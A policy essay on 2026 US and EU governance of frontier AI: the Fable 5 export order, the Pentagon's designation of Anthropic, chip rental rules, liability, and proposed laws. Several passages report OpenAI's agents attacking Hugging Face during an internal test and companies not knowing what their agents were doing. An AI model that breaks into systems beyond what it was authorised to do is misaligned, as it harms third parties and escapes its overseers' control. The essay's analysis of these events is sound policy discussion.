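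The directive put effective pressure on Anthropic, which changed its product and made commitments within three weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce". The directive also affected how other companies saw the voluntary system. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the government asked it to limit the first release to vetted partners. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government about a release.

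### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Bloomberg obtained the Commerce Department's letter and published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals anywhere. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The legal dispute is whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received a "release" of the model.

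Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating such access as an export is a considerable stretch. The user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. Mondaq points out that the three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 behind the department's older position on cloud software were still on its website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that already exists.

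The department could reply that people can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so repeated access amounts to a gradual release. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary programs. The rules on deemed exports cover source code, which people can read, but exclude object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source. The comparison is a good one, though distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a large program.

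Rozenshtein suggests that the order could instead rest on the models' answers. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack might be controlled. The user clearly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the problem of whether anything was released. But the letter named the models without identifying which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. The theory also supports a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on all use. To justify the wider ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

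The order was also much broader than one of the two provisions it cited, which concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. The other provision, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, is a better fit.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as frontier models. This is a reasonable account of the purpose of export law, but it doesn't show that the current rules treat a conversation with a model as an export.

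According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could also have used an exception for widely disseminated software. That defence fits awkwardly with Anthropic's best argument, which is that users never receive the model. If they don't receive it, it is hard to say that the company has disseminated it.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on what counts as an export. If so, the department could try the same theory again, which Mondaq warns could cover many other cloud products, especially security tools that look for software flaws.

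### Nationality as a test for an online service

Anthropic cut off Americans' access too, because an email address and a payment card don't show a user's citizenship. Blocking users outside the United States wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, other than permanent residents.

Many people also use a model without an account with its developer. A company may build Fable 5 into a sales tool or a coding program that thousands of its staff and customers use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check every internal tool, agent and automated process that might send requests to a controlled model. Anthropic would therefore have had to rely on these companies to check their own users.

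Even a good identity check would let many people through. If 100 million foreign nationals tried to use a model and the check stopped 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still get access. Those 100,000 would probably include a disproportionate number of spies and criminals, who have the strongest reason to borrow or buy an American identity.

Nationality is also a poor indicator of danger. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a British hospital's security team. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that these could include researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

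The 26 June exemption used a more practical test, because Anthropic can check a short list of named organisations much more easily than every user's nationality. Such a list suits Mythos 5, which already had a small group of trusted users, but not a product for the general public.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to worry about relying on American AI. At the G7 summit in June, France's President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch", it would hurt American AI companies and the economies that depend on them, according to National Law Review. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models, Kahn reported. Customers did have alternatives. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on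 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but this figure doesn't establish that the order made anyone switch.

### The export category for model weights

The Biden administration had earlier tried to control the weights themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and added an entry, 4E091, to the export control list to cover the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A related provision extended the control to some weights that companies produced abroad with American technology.

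The category excluded published weights. Officials also did not intend to control closed models that were less capable than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer could download something better. This is sensible, but it means fewer models are worth controlling as open models improve. Because open models were only months behind, the category would have been useful mainly for the newest closed models.

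Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations, unused, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June.

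Enforcing the control on model weights then would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that foreign users access a hosted model, so its weights don't cross the border. The control could have affected a company that wanted to run its model in a foreign data centre or give a copy to a foreign partner. It would have given the government a say in where copies of frontier models are kept, which matters because the risk of theft depends on the security of the building and network that hold each copy.

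Published weights are largely beyond this kind of control, for legal and practical reasons. American export rules generally don't apply to published software and technology, partly to protect free speech. And as Khawam writes, developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Licensing works when an identifiable exporter needs permission to send something to an identifiable recipient. After publication, people can copy the weights from one another, often without any American involved, so a later ban would mostly affect law-abiding American websites.

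American law could not easily control the leading open-weight models before publication either, because Chinese companies make them. Controlling chips is more promising, since a Chinese laboratory needs them to train a model before it can publish the weights.

### The rule on remote access to chips

The November 2026 rule targets the rental of chips in third countries. A Chinese company can, for example, send its training data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and use the chips there without importing any.

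Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit in H100 chips is therefore

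12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

That is about 95 standard servers with eight chips each. At 40% of full speed, 760 such chips would perform roughly 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a company needs to train the largest models in a reasonable time. But a laboratory could stay within the limit and perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Kimi K2.5 in about seven months. It could do smaller post-training runs much faster.

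The rule measures performance rather than counting chips, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 uses twice as much of the allowance. The limit doesn't adjust for better training methods.

Several provisions deal with likely evasions:

- Separate data centres count together if a network lets them work as one.
- The rule covers a customer from another country that trains a model for a Chinese company.
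- If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.
- A data centre that changes its customers after the chips arrive may need a new licence.

*Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if someone files a report. The rule also requires licences for most advanced-chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and adds restrictions for the United Arab Emirates. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports the department's stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The department put the rule into effect without first asking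 for public comments, but is accepting them until 19 January 2027.

The document that introduced this restriction also deleted 4E091. Export control had moved from hardware to weights in 2025 and to access in June 2026, and now it returned to hardware. The new rule also avoids the June order's main legal weakness. It requires a licence for sending a chip abroad, which nobody disputes is an export, and doesn't claim that renting one over the internet is an export too. Whether a licence is needed depends on who will use the chip.

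Checking customers should be easier as well. Few customers rent hundreds of chips from a data centre, and it can ask each of them for company records and the names of its owners. Anthropic would have had to check millions of individuals. Shell companies can still hide an owner, but investigating one costs little compared with the value of such a contract.

The rule has other gaps. It appears not to cover American data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, because those chips never leave the country. The government also can't recall chips that are already abroad. Existing data centres that exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and Morrison Foerster quotes the penalty for not getting one as "future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every few years, but much less so to one that is satisfied with the chips it has.

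American chip policy is inconsistent too. By May, the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If all of them were about as powerful as an H100, they would amount to more than 1,100 times the computing power that now requires a licence when a Chinese company rents it abroad. A government may reasonably want to decide each case itself, but restricting rentals achieves little if it approves direct sales on that scale. The rental rule is also too new for anyone to know how much training it has prevented.

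### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began before the export order and concerned limits on what the military could do with Claude. The department had used Claude since March 2025 under a special policy for government users. In September 2025 it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

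After negotiations failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that this has cost it billions of dollars in business.

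Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California struck down the designation under one of the laws. She found that it did not meet the law's requirements and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in the National Law Review, advises contractors to treat that designation as still in force.

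The Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The appeals case turned largely on whether the last item, like the others, requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that it does. The majority read "manipulate" as simply to arrange, operate or control, so it didn't matter why Anthropic restricted its model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the department had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Lin had concluded the opposite.

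Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the Act to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill would also count as a risk under the majority's reading.

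The majority is right that an army needs to know whether its equipment will work, but the department could have met that need by buying a different model for its own systems. The designation also restricts which tools other companies can use for defence work. That restriction may be justified where Claude is part of a weapon or command system, but is harder to justify for a contractor that uses Claude to draft routine documents.

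On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that a rehearing was likely because the court had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

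### Whether calling AI a weapon invites the state to claim it

Some people said Anthropic had brought the June order on itself. The company had called Mythos too dangerous for general release and then advertised the safeguards that made Fable 5 safe to sell. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you.

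The language probably helped the government legally. The export rule it cited requires a finding of unacceptable risk that military-intelligence agencies in certain countries will get the item. Mondaq doubts other parts of the order but says the models' reported offensive abilities gave this finding a factual basis. Many of those reports came from Anthropic. Even in its post about restoring the models, the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model.

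The language is less likely to have caused the government to act. The Defense Department made its demand in September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it was asking for fewer limits on an existing product. The immediate cause of the June order was a report Amazon sent officials about what Fable 5 could do, and the same report would still have caused a problem for a developer that described its models more modestly. Staying quiet about dangerous abilities would also have left defenders less prepared.

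Politics may have mattered more than either language or capability. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which he had already blacklisted. Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. But the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests the government's concern wasn't limited to one company it disliked.

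In these cases, the government has claimed a say in who may use frontier models, an early look at new ones, and use for its own purposes without the developer's limits, but it has not tried to own any. Those claims can conflict. In March, the Defense Department treated Anthropic's ability to restrict Claude as a security risk, and in June the Commerce Department switched off Fable 5 because it thought Anthropic's restrictions were too easy to bypass. To satisfy the Commerce Department, Anthropic needs the control over its models that the Defense Department regards as a reason not to buy them.

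## Which rules suit which properties of AI

Airliners, medicines and nuclear power stations can kill many people when they fail, yet private companies often make or run them and the public relies on them every day. They are neither ordinary software nor strategic weapons. Governments check them before use and monitor them afterwards, but do not keep them secret or reserve them for the state. Many critics of the nuclear-weapons model, including Afina and Lewis, recommend a similar approach to AI.

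### Hazardous civil industries

An aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator that a design is safe before airlines can carry passengers in it. A drug company tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then usually thousands, and needs approval before selling it. The operator of an American reactor needs a licence, and government inspectors work at the plant full time. Companies in all three industries must report serious failures, and regulators can ground aircraft, withdraw medicines or shut down reactors. In American aviation, a separate body investigates crashes, so the investigators are free to blame the regulator.

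Approval sometimes fails, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators had approved the aircraft after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, and they had not fully understood the flight software that contributed to both crashes. AI regulators could easily make the same mistake, because developers know their models best and run most of the tests. Afina and Lewis mention another precedent, the EU's reference laboratory for genetically modified food, which checks the methods that companies submit for detecting their modified crops. An AI counterpart could check developers' tests without repeating all of them.

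AI doesn't fit drug-style approval perfectly. Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, but a frontier model has too many uses to test them all, so they would have to test for a short list of dangerous abilities. Speed is a bigger problem. The US Food and Drug Administration normally aims to decide on a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, while open-weight models have recently taken about four months to match closed ones on a general index. By the end of a ten-month review, people could often already download a similar model. Regulators also can't recall weights from people's computers the way they can recall a medicine from pharmacies.

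### Rules on uses and liability

A rule on uses applies to what someone does with AI, regardless of which model they use. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. New York requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These rules assume that someone chose the use and that the authorities can find them.

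Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

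Critics of use rules object that punishment comes after the harm and that criminals ignore the rules anyway. Both points are true of most criminal law, which still deters many people. Use rules also let hospital and bank regulators apply what they know about their own fields. But they don't help much when an agent breaks into a system that no user told it to attack. The law then has to hold the developer or the operator responsible.

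Liability does this by making a company pay for the damage. It works only if the company has enough money. Suppose a firm is worth W and has a probability p of causing damage D. Its expected loss is

p × (the smaller of D and W)

A firm worth $10 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage bears an expected loss of only $0.1 billion, although the expected damage is $1 billion. If a $0.3 billion safety measure removed the risk, society would gain $0.7 billion, but the firm would lose $0.2 billion by paying for it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Awarding higher damages can't solve it, because no court can collect more than the firm has.

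A company like Anthropic, which investors recently valued at $965 billion, could in theory pay for $100 billion of damage. But its value would fall steeply after such a disaster, and shares aren't cash. Liability still deters a rich company more than it deters a small laboratory that publishes equally capable weights.

Victims also have to prove who caused the damage. The provider of a hosted model may have records of what an agent did, but there may be none if a stranger ran downloaded weights. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators. The right to sue wouldn't give victims the missing records.

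Compulsory insurance partly solves the money problem. If the firm in the example had to buy $50 billion of cover, an insurer would charge about $0.5 billion for the expected claims, plus its costs and profit. The firm would then save money by adopting the $0.3 billion safety measure, as long as the insurer lowered the premium to match the lower risk. But no insurer has the data to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and copies of one model can fail together and produce a huge number of claims.

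The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, because insurers would not cover the worst possible accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, operators of large reactors buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, operators across the country contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they run. The industry's liability is capped at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to deal with any further damage.

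The shared layer gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The safety body that operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident inspects their plants, and its ratings can affect their insurance premiums. But the $16 billion cap is far too low for the worst accidents. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion. The cap is therefore a subsidy, since taxpayers or victims would bear any costs above it.

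AI developers could form a similar pool. Ten companies that each promised $5 billion would raise $50 billion, and they would have good reason to inspect one another. The pool needs members that a court can identify and force to pay, so it would probably leave out foreign laboratories and anyone who alters downloaded model weights.

### Duties triggered by compute or capability

Some laws impose duties on developers once a model crosses a threshold, before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing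 systemic risk because of its capabilities.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under California's law, these are broadly risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

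| Law | Training threshold | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
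| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover is $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles California's law but adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

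The New York legislature's 2025 version of its AI law would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The weaker final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, relies on disclosure and reporting, so a company can still release a dangerous model if it describes the danger honestly and follows its own framework. The law does cover models before release. Infobae reports that large developers must summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally every three months and explain how they protect unreleased weights. New York has also opened a university centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate models independently, which should reduce the state's reliance on developers' own tests.

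The main objection to compute thresholds is that they measure the compute used to train a model rather than its danger. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index but took far less compute to train. If Epoch AI's compute estimates are right, the EU's presumption covers GPT-5 but the two American thresholds don't, and Kimi K2.5 falls below all three. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law does count later training by the same developer towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

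Compute still has a practical advantage as a trigger, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A capability test measures dangerous abilities more directly, but it requires a finished model, a good test and a model that performs as well as it can during the test. A sensible law would use compute to decide which models developers must test, then use the results to decide what else they must do. It would also need a power like the EU's to designate a model that was trained with little compute but has an unusually dangerous ability.

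The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported.

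In September, a spokesman for the European Commission said that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work well for a hosted model, because the provider can switch it off in Europe. A developer that publishes a model's weights still has systemic-risk duties, but the Commission could only get websites to remove the model and could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

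The AI Act also has a gap around testing, because it generally doesn't apply to models before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Developers may well challenge that interpretation in court. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January.

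Incident reporting works only if the company knows what happened. In early November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how many were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the companies had filed reports but sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that her staff had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

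New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred. If the law had applied last summer, lawyers could have argued about whether OpenAI's 72 hours began in late May, when one team saw agents reaching the internet, or on 20 July, when the company connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents. A law that requires companies to report incidents therefore also needs to require monitoring.

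The version of California's SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This would reward developers for submitting to outside checks, but certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. The defence could also protect developers from liability when a certifier had made a mistake.

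### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers voluntary rules. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and board oversight. The signers included Amodei and Huang, who disagree about chip exports.

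On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is the right problem to address after last summer's attacks. But the accord appears to have no legal force, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too strict.

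President Trump has also set up two bodies to coordinate policy and law enforcement:

- The Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. Clayton has suggested finance as a model, because regulators and banks developed risk models together, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. That precedent is mixed, since banks' own models badly underestimated mortgage losses before the 2008 crisis.
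- A Justice Department task force will coordinate cases against foreign agents, criminals and companies that misuse AI, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. This is mainly a way of enforcing rules on uses.

Congress has not yet passed any of the several stronger proposals before it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and any bill would need either his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

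The FRONTIER Act would apply above 10^26 operations and require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would therefore cover models that a company never intends to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured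 testing. Either limit might have kept it from applying to that attack.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. Some current models arguably have that ability already, so the bill could cover much more than its title suggests.

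Much of the disagreement in Congress is about state laws. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to preserve any state law that protects people better (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A draft Senate bill would also override state AI laws, while creating a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

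Industry representatives want one national standard because conflicting rules are expensive, especially for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, responded to a proposed three-year suspension of state laws by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This division is reasonable, but only if Congress deals with the catastrophic risks. Fiefia's own bill on frontier AI died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

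### Licensing and staged access

A licensing system moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the government found an imminent danger. Under a licensing system, such as the approval requirement in the proposed MONITOR Act, the developer has to satisfy the government before release. This difference largely decides whether a model is released when the evidence is unclear.

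The evidence will often be unclear. Suppose 1 in 50 new models is dangerous, and a test detects 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 500 models, it would stop 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, miss one, and stop 49 of the 490 harmless ones. About 84% of the models it stopped would be harmless.

Staged access reduces the harm from both kinds of mistake. The developer first gives the model to a small group of trusted users, then to more people as evidence accumulates. A harmless model that fails the test is delayed rather than banned, and a dangerous one that passes goes first to people who are unlikely to misuse it. For a model with strong cyber skills, the first users can be the people who repair important software. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview.

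Whoever chooses the trusted users has a lot of power. Companies have a commercial reason to choose their best customers, and governments may choose their political friends. A public body with published criteria would be better able to include hospitals, small software projects and allied countries. It would need short deadlines and court review, for the reasons American judges gave in the encryption cases.

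Licensing can also entrench large firms. A $10 million application would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 10% from one earning $100 million. The American state laws reduce this problem by placing their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. But a laboratory that publishes its model weights for free may earn much less than this threshold, so the exemption can favour the developers whose models are hardest to recall. A better rule would base safety duties on what a model can do and use public funds to pay for small developers' tests.

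A licence for open weights has almost no effect unless it is required before publication. A government could ban publication above some level of capability, require tests and a waiting period, or leave publication unrestricted. A ban would also stop researchers from studying the weights and businesses from running the model on their own computers. A waiting period would only delay those benefits and would give defenders time to prepare, but it works only in countries that require one. Regulators could reasonably start by asking how much more capable a new open model is than those people can already download, because withholding a model that is no better would not protect anyone.

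### Resilience and the test for extraordinary intervention

Resilience policy prepares likely targets for attack, on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will spread. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, as large technology companies already do. They would also reward people for reporting flaws in more kinds of products. To prevent biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. They would have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI help, so that governments can find gaps before an attacker does.

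These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker doesn't use AI. Some still need nearly complete coverage, because if 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the twentieth.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done too little. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. People also find it satisfying when the companies that create a risk bear the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, because it will need that skill for future technologies too.

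That is good long-term advice, but a hospital with old software may have only a few months before attackers can download a stronger model. If Congress can't organise help that quickly, temporary restrictions on the most dangerous models become more valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan see an advantage in resilience imposing no costs on AI companies. A levy on frontier developers would give up that advantage, but it could pay for hospitals' defences without depending on Congress for money each year.

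Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to identify extraordinary interventions: the rule is precautionary, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. A rule needs a stronger justification for each criterion it meets, and also if a less restrictive measure would work. New York's reporting duties are only mildly extraordinary, because a legislature passed them and they don't stop anyone from releasing a model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be less extraordinary than the June directive against Fable 5, because Congress would have set its limits in advance.

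The criterion of direct responsibility works well for misuse, where the criminal is more responsible than the company that made the tool. But when agents attack someone without human instruction, the company can be the party most directly responsible. OpenAI, for example, chose to run the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A rule on how companies contain their agents would restrict that party, and after such attacks it would also respond to demonstrated harm. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, strict rules on testing agents are therefore easier to justify than strict rules on releasing models.

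### International control

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers used and secured their systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also supported the idea of an agency like the IAEA. Such an agency would depend on states admitting inspectors and on the inspectors being able to measure what matters.

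Inspectors could verify some things about AI much more easily than others:

| What a state might promise | Could inspectors check it? |
|---|---|
| Not to build a very large data centre in secret | Fairly well, from its power use and construction |
| To keep advanced chips at declared sites | Fairly well, if they can count the chips or track their location |
| Not to train a model above a compute limit | Only with access to the chips and training records |
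| Not to improve a model with a small later training run | Poorly |
| Not to keep secret copies of a model | Barely at all |

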